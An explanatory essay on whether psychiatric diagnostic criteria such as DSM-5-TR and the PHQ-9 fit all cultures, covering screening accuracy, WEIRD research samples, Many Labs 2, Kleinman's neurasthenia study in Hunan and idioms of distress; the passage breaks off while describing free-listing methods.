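# How mental disorders vary across cultures, and whether one set of diagnostic criteria fits everyone

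## Diagnostic criteria and the ways culture could change what they find

Psychiatrists diagnose depression, schizophrenia, anxiety and other mental disorders throughout the world, mostly using criteria that grew out of European and North American medicine. People in different cultures describe these conditions differently, bring different complaints to a doctor and receive different diagnoses. Cross-cultural psychiatry, which studies this variation, took shape in the 1950s. Its longest-running dispute is whether the disorders themselves vary from place to place, or people everywhere have the same disorders but express them differently. The answer affects whether one set of criteria can serve everyone, and whether software built to detect mental disorder in one population will work in another.

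Culture here means the beliefs, values and habits that members of a group learn from one another, including habits of noticing and talking about distress.

### How clinicians diagnose depression

No blood test or brain scan confirms depression. *Cultural considerations in the classification of mental disorders* (Gureje, Lewis-Fernandez and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that what counts as a psychiatric disorder currently rests on experts' best judgment, because fixed biological markers do not exist. The experts set out their judgment as diagnostic criteria, which are the symptoms, durations and impairments that a manual requires for a diagnosis. The two dominant manuals are the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), whose current edition is DSM-5-TR, and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD),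 now in its eleventh revision.

Major depression shows how the criteria work. The DSM-5-TR list, which appears in full in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), has nine symptoms:

- low mood
- loss of interest or pleasure
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowness that other people can see
- fatigue
- feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt
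- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A person must have at least five of these symptoms during the same two weeks, and the symptoms must be a change from how the person was before. One of the five must be low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with work, social life or another important part of life. The clinician has to rule out drugs, other medical conditions, psychotic disorders and any past episode of mania.

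These rules allow 227 different combinations of symptoms. One patient might have low mood, weight loss, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, and another might have loss of interest, fatigue, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death. Both qualify, though they share only fatigue. So depression has many presentations (the sets of symptoms that people show or report when seeking help or being assessed) even without cultural differences. The clinician also has to judge when guilt is "excessive" and, after a death or financial ruin, weigh the person's history and the local norms for expressing distress over a loss.

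ICD-11 has a similar rule but adds hopelessness, making a list of ten symptoms. It is stricter after a bereavement, when the symptoms should last at least a month and include something unusual in normal grief. Under the previous revision, ICD-10, a patient had to have two of three core symptoms, one of which was fatigue. ICD-11 no longer treats fatigue as a core symptom, which matters for people whose main complaint is exhaustion. ICD-11 kept a symptom count for depression, although according to *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter*, the new manual generally avoids exact counts and durations unless good evidence supports them, partly to leave room for cultural variation.

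Ryder, Zhao and Chentsova-Dutton (2017), in *Disordered Mood in Cultural-Historical Context*, point out that researchers who select patients with a manual that requires low mood or loss of interest cannot then discover that those symptoms are central to depression. People with neither symptom were already excluded. To find out whether some culture has a form of depression without them, researchers would need to select participants on other grounds.

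### From criteria to a score

Diagnosis takes time and trained people. The reference standard in research is a semi-structured interview, in which a clinician covers set topics but can ask follow-up questions and consider other explanations. Fully scripted interviews are cheaper because someone without clinical training can read out the questions, but they may be less accurate. A questionnaire that people fill in alone is the cheapest option.

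The Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9, turns the nine DSM symptoms of depression into nine items, such as "little interest or pleasure in doing things". Respondents rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. A total of 10 is the usual cut-off for a positive screen. Kroenke and Spitzer (2002), in *The PHQ-9*, also describe using it for diagnosis by checking whether five or more of the nine symptoms are present. The cut-off is looser than the DSM criteria because ten points can come from sleep, fatigue, appetite and concentration alone, with no low mood or loss of interest, and nobody checks whether an illness or a drug explains those symptoms.

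How good is the cut-off? Köse, Petzold and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool*, cite a pooled analysis that put both sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test flags) and specificity (the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged) at 85% when judged against semi-structured interviews. The share of people who screen positive then follows from the prevalence, meaning the share who really have the disorder:

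share positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

A positive screen is not enough to diagnose depression. If 5% of a population is depressed, 18.5% will screen positive, and more than three quarters of those people will not be depressed.

Köse and colleagues applied the formula to a large US health survey in which 788 of 8,301 people (9.5%) scored 10 or more. But with a specificity of 85%, about 15% should have screened positive even if nobody was depressed. Specificity in the general population must have been higher than in the studies that measured it, so an accuracy figure from one population may not hold in another. The survey results were compatible with a wide range of true rates. An earlier analysis of European data, which Köse and colleagues also discuss, could not establish any difference in prevalence between countries, despite large differences in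 how many people screened positive.

A detector is software that infers a mental disorder or its severity from text, speech, images or behaviour. A label is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a detector, such as a clinician's diagnosis or a PHQ-9 total of 10 or more.

### Five things that can differ between groups

Ryder and colleagues describe a 1996 survey of ten sites, which found that the share of people who had ever had major depression ranged from 1.5% in Taiwan to 19.0% in Lebanon. Groups could differ this much because of how common the disorder is, what people feel, what they report, how assessors interpret it, or which patterns count as disorder at all. The survey figures alone do not show which of these contributed to the gap.

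Suppose a woman in her fifties goes to a clinic with fatigue and headaches. For a month she has also been sleeping badly, eating little and losing track of conversations, and she can barely do her job. She is sad most of the day but has told nobody. Headaches are not among the DSM symptoms of major depression, but her other four complaints are. She qualifies for the diagnosis only if her sadness also counts, because she then has five symptoms, including low mood.

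*How common the disorder is.* If the main factory in her town has closed and many of her neighbours are in the same state, depression may really be more common there than in the next town, even if it looks the same in both. Culture can contribute to such differences by making some misfortunes more distressing than others. Ryder and colleagues cite a study in which poor school results were more strongly associated with depression among Chinese adolescents than among American ones.

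Culture could change what a person feels. One woman might be sad after a loss, while a woman elsewhere with the same loss might feel heavy and worn out but hardly sad, or might feel mainly guilt. If experience differs in this way, even tactful questioning will not bring out sadness in the second woman, because she feels little or none.

A patient may not mention sadness because she thinks that doctors treat bodies and that sadness is her own business. She may also be ashamed. Ryder and colleagues describe a sample of Turkish women who had migrated to Germany, in which stigma was associated with psychological symptoms but not with somatic (bodily) ones, such as pain or poor sleep. A woman who expects to lose face by mentioning sadness has good reason to mention her headaches first. On the PHQ-9, she might deny any low mood and still score 10 from her answers about sleep, appetite, fatigue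 and concentration. The questionnaire could therefore flag her, while an interviewer applying the criteria to the same answers would not.

Two doctors may interpret the same patient's bodily complaints differently. One orders a brain scan, while the other notices that she is close to tears, and the DSM allows observed tearfulness to count as low mood. The review *Cultural Variations in the Clinical Presentation of Depression and Anxiety* (2001) warns that clinicians who misread bodily complaints may order needless tests or give the wrong treatment. In many groups, such complaints are an idiom of distress, a shared way of expressing suffering. The review rejects the old belief that this is a non-Western habit, because people everywhere express distress through the body.

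Culture could change which patterns count as disorder. A patient's doctor, sister and priest might agree on every detail of how she feels but disagree about whether she is ill. Ryder and colleagues cite an ethnography from Iran in the 1970s, in which people saw serious distress as the consequence of living a moral life in a fallen world. They also cite research in which older Russians were less likely than older Americans to call depression an illness and more likely to call it a normal part of ageing. Better interviewing would not settle this kind of disagreement, because nobody is missing any facts about the patient.

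Researchers can easily mistake one of these for another. Suppose that 10% of people are depressed in each of two towns, and that a questionnaire has a specificity of 95% in both. Its sensitivity is 85% in the town where people answer openly, but 45% in the town where many depressed people hide their sadness. By the formula above, 13% of the open town and 9% of the reticent one will screen positive, and a careless reader will conclude that depression is less common in the reticent town. Researchers can compare scores safely only if people with the same underlying severity give the same answers on average, whatever their group. This property is called measurement invariance.

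### Universalism, relativism and the view between them

Universalists hold that mental disorders are the same everywhere and that culture affects only their outward symptoms. This was the dominant view when the field began. Antić (2021), a history of those years published in *Transcultural Psychiatry*, describes psychiatrists who treated cultural differences as a "veneer" of symptoms over a common core. In 1959 John Rees, then head of the World Federation for Mental Health, told its conference that he saw no basic differences between what he had heard in Africa and what is found in other countries, apart from the cultural determinants of some symptoms. On this view, the woman with the headaches has the same disorder as anyone else with depression, and the clinician has to look past the headaches to find it.

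Relativists reply that there may be no common underlying condition. In their view, what people experience as illness, and where they draw its boundary, depends on their culture, so a condition can be real and still exist only in some places. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman used the term "category fallacy" for applying one culture's diagnosis in another without showing that it is valid there. Stier (2013), in *Normative preconditions for the assessment of mental disorder*, defends a version of the relativist view, arguing that judgments of disorder depend on social and moral norms and that, if norms vary with time and place, psychiatry cannot claim to know what a disorder is "in itself".

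The reply *On the concept of the normative in the assessment of mental disorder* (2014) argues that part of this is uninteresting. If a society's demands are hard on people of a certain temperament, more of them will develop certain disorders, but this makes disorder relative only in the way that water's boiling point is. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, but boiling is still a physical fact. The comparison seems right about how often disorders occur. It is a weaker objection to the claim that norms determine which states are disorders, because nobody needs a norm to tell whether water is boiling.

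A middle view holds that disorders have a shared core but that culture shapes the symptoms themselves, not just how they appear on the surface. Ryder and colleagues think of symptoms as emerging from loops that run through culture, mind and brain. The woman with the headaches, for example, might have learned to watch her body for signs of trouble, so she notices her tiredness, worries about it, sleeps worse and becomes more tired. Her fatigue would then be a real and prominent part of her illness that culture had helped to cause. Someone who holds this view can accept that depression exists everywhere and still doubt that a single checklist detects it equally well everywhere.

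Writers classify the positions on this question differently. Costa, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Non-clinical Psychosocial Mental Health Support Programmes*, use a scheme by Brossard and Chandler in which even universalists accept that culture influences how disorders appear. Its intermediate position, "split relativism", treats some disorders as universal and others as specific to a culture, so the answer for schizophrenia may differ from the answer for depression. Poole, in *Debate*, an exchange over whether psychiatry still needs the concept of culture, grants that societies differ in what they regard as pathological, but objects that cross-cultural psychiatrists put difference ahead of what people have in common, which makes patients seem exotic and risks alienating them.

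In *Der Aufbau der Psychose* ("The Structure of Psychosis", 1923), the German psychiatrist Karl Birnbaum gave an older and more exact version of the idea of a core and a surface. He separated the pathogenic features of an illness, which come from its cause, from its pathoplastic features, which give it colour and content and come from the patient's personality, history and surroundings. A delusion of persecution might be pathogenic, while the identity of the persecutor, such as a demon or the secret police, might be pathoplastic. The distinction is useful, but culture may belong in both categories. *Cultural lenses of the utility of the ICD-11-PD model* (2022), a paper on personality disorders and Peru, lists culture as a pathogenic agent as well, on the grounds that collectivist societies can foster dependency and individualist ones egocentric traits. Those are sweeping claims about very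 large groups, but if culture does help to cause a disorder, removing its influence will not leave the disorder intact.

### Why nation, ethnicity, language and race are poor stand-ins for culture

Researchers cannot measure culture directly, so they usually record nationality, first language, or self-reported race or ethnicity instead. Each of these only partly reflects culture. Countries differ in their health services, incomes and laws as well as in their beliefs, and people who share a language may have little else in common. Race is an even worse substitute because it affects how other people, including doctors, treat a person. A racial gap in diagnosis may reflect that treatment rather than the patients' beliefs. Gureje and colleagues warn against treating "black" and "white" people, or "developed" and "developing" countries, as if each group had a single culture. They cite the colonial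 psychiatrist J. C. Carothers, who failed to detect obsessions among his African patients and attributed this to their "poorly developed frontal lobes".

Well-meant categories have the same problem. Australian services use the label "culturally and linguistically diverse", which, as Costa and colleagues note, lumps all minorities together, hides the differences between them and treats white English speakers as the default. One person's ideas about a disorder can also vary. In one study that Ryder and colleagues cite, Chinese people with depression often switched between locating it in the heart and in the brain, which had different implications. Recording someone as "Chinese" doesn't show which idea they were using.

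Clinicians commonly hold that a belief or experience shared by a patient's culture should not count as a symptom, however strange it looks from outside. The diagnosis can therefore depend on which group they treat as the patient's culture. The usual choice is a religious, national or ethnic group, but Rashed (2013), in *Culture, salience, and psychiatric diagnosis*, criticises this as an impoverished definition of culture. A patient may nominally belong to a group but share few of its beliefs.

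Researchers can also wrongly attribute differences to culture. Antić finds that the Western founders of cross-cultural psychiatry explained illness in Africa and Asia by custom and tradition while their colleagues at home were studying class, work and poverty. At a congress in 1965, audience members asked Eric Wittkower, one of those founders, why he had said so little about class, education or occupation, and got curt answers. The psychiatrists who pressed this point were largely African, Asian and Eastern European. The same mistake is possible in the town with the closed factory. If its people come from an ethnic minority and score high on the PHQ-9, a study that recorded ethnicity but not employment would report a cultural difference, when the loss of the factory might well explain the scores.

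## Whom psychology and psychiatry have studied

Psychologists and psychiatrists have done most of their research on people from a few rich countries, especially Americans. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan called these participants WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), a term researchers still use. They argued that behavioural scientists draw conclusions about people in general from this narrow group, and that its members are often unusual, which makes them one of the worst groups to generalize from. Counting participants is enough to show how narrow the samples are, but finding out whether WEIRD people are unusual requires experiments in other societies.

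### Counting the participants

Henrich and colleagues relied on a 2008 study by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett to show how narrow the samples were. Arnett counted the samples published from 2003 to 2007 in six leading American journals, each from a different branch of psychology. The United States supplied 68% of the samples, and Western industrialized countries as a whole supplied 96%, although they had 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

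A decade later, Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2020), in *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, repeated the count for the same six journals.

| Origin of samples | 2003–2007 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 62% |
| Other English-speaking countries | 14% | 14% |
| Europe | 13% | 17% |
| Asia | 3% | 4% |
| Africa, Latin America, Middle East, Israel | 1% or less each | 1% or less each |

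The American share fell, but Europe accounted for most of the difference. The fall may also be partly due to how samples were counted. Under Arnett's method, an article with six American studies and one from elsewhere counts as half American. When Thalmayer and colleagues counted every sample separately, the American share in the social psychology journal was 74% instead of 60%, although the shares in the other journals hardly changed. The social psychology journal also relied less on students than before, mainly because researchers had turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Its workers tend to be younger, better educated and less religious than the general population.

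In the newest count, Martingano, Trivedi-Bateman and Gauger (2026) found that 59% of the samples were American in 1,217 studies published by six leading journals in 2024. The American share varies so much between journals (it was 77% in the *Journal of Family Psychology* in the previous count) that a three-point difference between two counts may mean little. *Child development research draws predominantly from North America* (2026) also reports only modest change over a decade, with very few samples from the low- and middle-income countries where most children live.

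Counts of American journals might exaggerate the problem, since Americans naturally publish there. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026), in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*, therefore looked at five British journals from 2021 to 2023. Only 17.7% of the 1,293 samples were American, but 67.6% were Western and 1.2% African. Another 13.1% had no stated country, and without them the Western share is about 78%. So the imbalance has shrunk a little, but the change is mostly a shift from American samples to those from other Western countries.

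### Are these participants unusual?

To find out whether WEIRD people are typical, Henrich and colleagues gathered experiments that researchers had run in more than one population. They compared industrialized with small-scale societies, Western with non-Western industrialized societies, Americans with other Westerners, and university-educated Americans or students with other adults. In many of the experiments, the WEIRD group was at or near one end of the range.

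One example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equal line whose end strokes open outwards. In the 1960s a team tested it in 16 societies, 14 of them small-scale, by adjusting the lines until people judged them equal. For American undergraduates, the line with arrowheads had to be about a fifth longer than the other, the largest effect of any group. San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The team suspected that people learn the illusion by growing up around buildings with square corners.

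Another example is the Ultimatum Game from economics, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of real money with a stranger, who can accept or refuse. If the stranger refuses, both get nothing. Players in industrialized countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. Some researchers took this as evidence of an evolved human sense of fairness. But researchers later ran such games in 23 societies, and in some of the smallest, people made low offers and did not refuse them.

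Students are not always the most unusual group, however. In the Dictator Game, one player divides a sum of money and the other cannot refuse the split. American adults, sampled in Missouri, gave away 47% on average, the highest share among 15 societies and nearly double that of the Hadza foragers of Tanzania. American first-year students, the group psychologists usually test, gave 32%, well inside the range of the other societies.

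Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggest in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* that such results may reflect different interpretations of the game rather than deep psychological differences. Someone who takes the money as a gift from a visitor may accept any share of it, while someone who takes the offer as a test of fairness may not, even if both care equally about fairness. Henrich and colleagues had anticipated a more general worry about methods. They point out that the same methods also find similarities between societies, and that few of their examples compare averages of people's answers to questions about themselves, which are notoriously hard to compare across cultures. Research on depression cannot use this second defence, because it relies heavily on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9.

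Their review also includes many similarities. People in different societies largely agree on which emotion a face expresses, although culture also has a smaller effect. Students in most of 51 countries show the same five broad dimensions of personality. The association between depression and the way people explain events in their lives was about as strong in student samples as in others, though most of these participants were probably American.

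Otherwise the review leaves out mental disorder, because Henrich and colleagues wanted to test what psychologists had assumed to be universal, whereas research on mental disorder is about how individuals differ. They add that this research has found much evidence of both variability and universality. The review's examples are a good reason to check whether findings about depression hold elsewhere, but they are not evidence that those findings fail.

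### From a narrow sample to a general claim

The counts of participants leave open whether a finding from American students holds for everyone else, though people often take them to show that it does not. Researchers who tested the Müller-Lyer illusion abroad could not detect it in two populations, but another illusion, which depends on perspective drawing, varied little between the populations they tested. Nobody could have predicted from the nationality of the first participants which illusion would also appear elsewhere.

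A narrow sample is good enough for some purposes. Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, argues that an experiment designed to test a theory only has to check whether the predicted effect appears in the people studied. Biologists do the same when they study genetically identical mice. Sherman sees a problem when researchers write that "people" behave in a certain way, but would have them word their claims more carefully rather than recruit more widely. Henrich and colleagues agree in part, accepting that any sample will do if the question is whether humans can show an effect at all.

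Sherman also doubts that anyone could test a finding on all peoples. There are hundreds of cultures, and one researcher could spend much of a career testing a single result around the world.

But Sherman sets a stricter standard for applied research. A programme to stop teenagers from smoking has to work in every population that will receive it, so researchers must test it on samples that represent those populations. Diagnostic criteria and screening questionnaires are also applied tools. A health service that uses the PHQ-9 needs evidence from people like its own patients, though not from every culture. Sherman's defence of convenient samples therefore does not justify a clinic in borrowing a cut-off from another country and assuming that it works.

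### The same experiments in 36 countries

If culture shapes most psychological findings, the same experiment should give different results in different places. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), the largest test of this kind discussed here, found less variation than the WEIRD critique might suggest. The team repeated 28 published findings, none of them about mental disorder, with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. They tested each finding in about half of their 125 samples. They translated the materials into 16 languages, according to slides about the project (Klein, 2018).

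About half of the findings replicated, 15 by the usual statistical threshold and 14 by a much stricter one. The median effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

For 11 of the 28 findings, the results varied between experiment sites by more than chance would explain. Klein and colleagues measured this variation with tau, the standard deviation of the true effect from site to site. Tau was above 0.20 for only one finding and around 0.10 for eight others. If an effect averages 0.60 and tau is 0.10, the true effect would lie between about 0.40 and 0.80 in 95% of sites, so its size would vary but it would hardly ever disappear.

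Findings that failed to replicate overall also tended to fail at every site. Among the effects that were near zero on average, only one varied significantly between sites. This counts against the common excuse that a replication failed because its participants came from the wrong culture. Results also differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD countries.

These comparisons were a weak test of culture, however, as Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*. The three people who wrote the original WEIRD paper are among them, so they are hardly neutral. Americans made up 39% of the participants. The researchers who ran the comparisons recruited at universities and on Mechanical Turk, so even participants in poorer countries were likely to be educated, comfortable with computers and fairly well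 off. More than 700 million adults have never been to school, and recruiting at universities misses them.

The large total number of participants does not solve this problem. It gave the project a good chance of detecting small average effects, but not differences between cultures, because the cultures in the sample were too similar. The team also did not choose the 28 findings on the basis of a theory that predicted they would vary. Half of the findings did not replicate, and if those effects do not exist, they cannot vary between cultures.

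Still, when Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the Many Labs 2 data with other measures of culture, the differences grew only slightly and the main conclusions stood. The project is decent evidence that some psychological effects are similar among educated people in many countries. It leaves open whether the same effects hold in a farming village and whether symptoms of depression vary across cultures.

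### One label for very different societies

To compare cultures, the Many Labs 2 team turned WEIRD into a scale. They scored each country on the five traits the letters stand for, then split the countries into two groups at the average score. This put Chile in the same group as Germany and Sweden, and Uruguay and Costa Rica in the other. A university in the United Arab Emirates counted as "non-rich" even though it had gold-plated pillars. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues object that WEIRD was a memorable way to make psychologists notice whom they were studying, not a theory of how cultures differ. The 2010 paper warns that its comparisons do not form a single scale.

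But the word makes this mistake easy, because it divides humanity into two groups. In a commentary printed with the original paper, the anthropologists Rita Astuti and Maurice Bloch call its way of categorizing non-WEIRD populations misleading. An office worker in Tokyo and a forager in the Kalahari have little in common except that neither is Western. A depression study in Tokyo would make the literature less Western, but readers would learn little from it about depression in the Kalahari.

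Western populations are no more uniform than non-Western ones. The blog Replication Index observes that the usual participants were often white, middle-class American college students, who do not represent even their own country. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a proposal that researchers learn from the variety within their samples, for example by checking whether the few black participants in a mostly white sample gave different results. A few people can reveal only a very large difference, though, and readers often do not know who took part. In the British journals, Petrutiu and colleagues found that authors reported education for 53% of samples and social class or income for about a quarter.

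### Patients and field studies

Clinical research has the same imbalance. The six journals in Arnett's count included the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, which specialized in mental disorder. Of the 150 samples that Petrutiu and colleagues found in the *British Journal of Clinical Psychology*, 80% were Western, four came from Asia, and none came from Africa. Genetic studies of mental disorder also draw mainly on people of European ancestry.

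Clinical psychology may also have paid less attention to culture than other branches of psychology. Thalmayer and colleagues cite a 2013 review by the cross-cultural psychologist Fons van de Vijver, who counted it among the least internationalized branches. According to that review, clinical researchers tend either to import Western models wholesale or to study syndromes they regard as peculiar to one culture. Importing the models takes their universality for granted, while concentrating on such syndromes exaggerates cultural differences. Neither approach tests how well the ordinary criteria for depression fit people outside the West.

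Before publishing its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested the criteria at eleven academic centres, all in the United States and Canada. The World Health Organization tested the guidelines for its own manual, ICD-11, with clinicians in 13 countries, including Brazil, China, India, Nigeria and Tunisia, who used them on about 1,800 patients.

The ICD-11 sample is far more varied than most in the psychology journals, but the study mainly tested whether clinicians could use the guidelines and agree on a diagnosis. They might agree perfectly and still miss something that matters to patients if the guidelines do not mention it. All of the patients had also reached a mental health service, so the sample left out people who had gone instead to a healer, a priest or a family doctor, or had told nobody about their distress.

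## Studies that ask people about distress in their own terms

To find out whether depression is the same everywhere, researchers can look for people who match a manual's list of symptoms. They can also ask people what troubles them, what they call it and what they think caused it. Arthur Kleinman did both in one Chinese clinic around 1980, and both sides of the dispute over whether mental disorders are universal have relied on his results.

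### Neurasthenia in Hunan

Neurasthenia means a lack of nerve strength. The American neurologist George Beard popularized the term in the nineteenth century for exhaustion with aches, dizziness, stomach upsets and irritability. In the early 1900s the idea reached China, where it became *shenjing shuairuo*, a weakness of the channels that carry vital energy through the body. By the 1980s it was the main diagnosis for as many as 80% of psychiatric outpatients in mainland China.

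Families could accept neurasthenia without shame because it suggested overtaxed nerves rather than insanity. It was also politically safe. During the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), Maoists regarded depression as wrong political thinking, and people who admitted to being unhappy risked suspicion. *Political Depression and the Afterlives of Neurasthenia* points out that the devastation of those years was still recent when Kleinman arrived at the Hunan Medical College in 1980.

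Kleinman studied 100 outpatients with neurasthenia, combining psychiatric assessment with anthropological fieldwork. In *Neurasthenia and depression* (1982), he reported that 87 of them met the criteria for major depressive disorder in DSM-III, the edition then in use. Many also had an anxiety disorder, and 44 had undiagnosed chronic pain. Yet *Beyond "somatization" and "psychologization"*, a later comparison of Chinese and Canadian outpatients, reports that Kleinman's patients described mainly bodily distress.

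A universalist can say that these people had depression all along and that their doctors called it by the wrong name. Many Chinese psychiatrists came to agree, and in the mid-1980s those in universities began to diagnose depression instead, although China's own manual kept neurasthenia. Treatment results seemed to support this view, since Kleinman judged that 70% of the patients with major depression improved substantially on antidepressants.

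But fewer patients cut back on seeking help, and far fewer felt less impaired in their social lives. For three quarters of the 100 patients, the social meaning and uses of the illness mainly concerned work. A patient whose headaches were the only accepted reason for leaving a hated job might still need them after sleeping better. Antidepressants can also relieve anxiety and some kinds of pain, so the improvement does not show that these patients had depression in particular.

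Kleinman thought it most useful to see neurasthenia as an experience of illness that biology and culture shape together. He did not conclude that it was simply depression under another name. In some patients it was related to depression or another disease, and in others to an accepted way of expressing distress and coping with trouble.

### The category fallacy

Kleinman's argument against the category fallacy runs roughly as follows:

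1. Psychiatrists developed the criteria for depression from Western patients and research, choosing symptoms that seemed to belong together there.
2. Many of those symptoms, such as fatigue and poor sleep, are common everywhere, so some people in any society will match the list.
3. Finding such people shows that clinicians can apply the criteria in that society. With training, they may even agree closely on who qualifies.
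4. A valid disorder requires more. The symptoms have to belong together in that society too, and they have to separate people who are ill from people who are only poor, bereaved or overworked.
5. So finding people who meet the criteria does not establish that the criteria mark a valid disorder there.

The conclusion is modest. It allows that depression may well be a valid disorder in China, and asks for evidence beyond the matches.

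A large overlap was to be expected among these patients, because their doctors had already given them a diagnosis that included fatigue and poor sleep, which are also on the DSM list. The criteria require several symptoms at once, so 87 out of 100 patients would be unlikely to meet them by chance, but the matches are weaker evidence than they would be in a random group.

A Chinese psychiatrist could also make the comparison in reverse, taking the description of neurasthenia to a clinic in Boston and finding that many depressed Americans fit it. Few people there would conclude that the patients really had neurasthenia, but the overlap alone gives no reason to prefer one diagnosis to the other.

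In another example from Antić, the psychiatrist Julian Leff took a Western list of emotions to non-Western communities, found that their languages had fewer distinct terms for those emotions, and inferred that the people were less psychologically differentiated. They may instead have distinguished emotions in other ways. On the Micronesian atoll of Ifaluk, *song* is justified anger at someone who has broken a taboo, and *metagu* includes the fear that a superior's *song* arouses. English has no single word for either, so English speakers would also seem less differentiated if they were tested with a list of emotions from Ifaluk.

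The Ifaluk words come from fieldwork that Jenkins, Kleinman and Good (1991) describe in *Cross-cultural studies of depression*. They doubt that an illness centred on guilt is the same as one centred on the body. The DSM of the time defined depression as a mood disorder with associated bodily symptoms, and they consider this division between mind and body a Western assumption. They cite patients in Nigeria who complained of heat in the head or a crawling sensation like worms and ants, and people of Mexican descent who spoke of "brainache".

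These differences in what people report are striking, but they don't establish Jenkins and colleagues' stronger conclusion that unpleasant emotions are not basically the same across cultures. The Nigerian patients may have felt much the same as depressed patients elsewhere and described it differently. Their remark that Tahitians seldom experience anger has the same problem, since an observer can see whether people show anger but has to infer whether they feel it.

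The category fallacy is still a concern with newer diagnoses. DSM-5-TR includes prolonged grief disorder and tells clinicians to allow for local norms of mourning. *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief* objects that this advice assumes the disorder exists outside the dozen or so countries where researchers have studied it. It also quotes a critic, Murphy, who adds that Westerners too may experience many disorders in ways that reflect their cultural heritage.

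### Could one failure have many signs?

Universalists can reply with a definition from Jerome Wakefield, a professor of social work who writes on the philosophy of psychiatry. He defines a mental disorder as a harmful dysfunction, meaning that some mechanism in the person fails to do what it evolved to do, and the failure harms the person by the standards of their society. Both parts are necessary, so an inborn difficulty with reading would not be a disorder in a society without writing, because it does no harm there.

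On this definition, a diagnosis can be valid where nobody recognizes it, if the dysfunction occurs there. People presumably share whatever mechanisms regulate mood after a loss or defeat. If one of these mechanisms fails, a person in Hunan may notice headaches and exhaustion, while a person in Boston may notice sadness and guilt. The symptoms of many other diseases also vary between people. One person having a heart attack has crushing chest pain and another has only nausea and breathlessness, but cardiologists regard both as having the same disease.

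That is a good argument that different complaints do not prove different disorders, though it does not show that the patients in Hunan and Boston have the same one. A cardiologist can examine the artery, but nobody has identified the mechanism that fails in depression, so nobody can check whether it is the same in both patients.

People in Hunan could also have met the diagnostic criteria without any psychological mechanism having failed. Someone who had recently lived through the Cultural Revolution might sleep badly, tire easily and see little to hope for even if their mind was working as it should. Wakefield has argued that even in the United States, the DSM criteria count a good deal of ordinary sadness as disorder.

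On the middle view between universalism and relativism, "major depression" might name a family of conditions. The Hunan patients could then have one of these conditions without having the American one.

### Idioms of distress

The anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idioms of distress" in 1981. An idiom can be a word, a bodily complaint or a behavior. It does not have to match any diagnosis, and people may use the same idiom for a bad week and a serious illness.

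In *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men*, Wahid, Sarker and colleagues (2021) interviewed 60 men aged 18 to 29 in a slum in Dhaka, Bangladesh. They began with ordinary Bangla words for sadness and worry, but the men in the first six interviews kept using the English word "tension", so the team added questions about it.

The men used the word for a range of states. Mild tension could motivate a man. Worse tension involved repeated worrying and bodily complaints, and the most severe involved losing interest in things and thinking of suicide. A doctor whose patient reports tension therefore has to ask how bad it is. *Understanding Depression Symptom Heterogeneity in South Asian Minority Groups*, a review of research on people of South Asian descent living outside South Asia, treats tension as something like enduring stress rather than a symptom of depression, which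 would miss the most severe cases in Dhaka.

The men also talked about the *mon*, which means both heart and mind. One 19-year-old said he sometimes got dizzy when his *mon* was bad. It is hard to say whether this complaint is psychological or somatic, and he could describe it without making that distinction.

"Thinking too much" is a much more widespread idiom. *Explanatory models of depression in sub-Saharan Africa* (Mayston, Frissa and colleagues, 2020) found it among the ways people in the region describe depression. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe call it *kufungisisa*. The review of South Asian minorities likewise found that repetitive negative thinking was common, perhaps linked to trauma.

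Western psychologists would call much of this rumination, but neither the DSM list nor the PHQ-9 includes it. The closest item is trouble concentrating. Someone whose mind is crowded with worries may well have trouble concentrating but might not describe the problem that way.

"Thinking too much" is broader than "depression", though. It often comes with irritability, headaches and being easily startled, so it spans what the manuals separate into mood and anxiety disorders. People may also use the phrase for what they suffer from or for what they believe made them ill.

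### Free listing, and three syndromes in Madagascar

Researchers who want to collect such terms systematically often use free listing. An interviewer asks an open question, such as what problems people in the area have, and writes down every answer in the speaker's own words. The team groups similar answers and counts them. It then holds longer interviews with people who know the subject well, often healers, nurses or others the first group would go to for help. Some teams finish with a pile sort, in which participants put symptoms they think belong together into the same pile. The pile sort bears on the fourth step of Kleinman's argument because it tests whether local people think the symptoms form a group.

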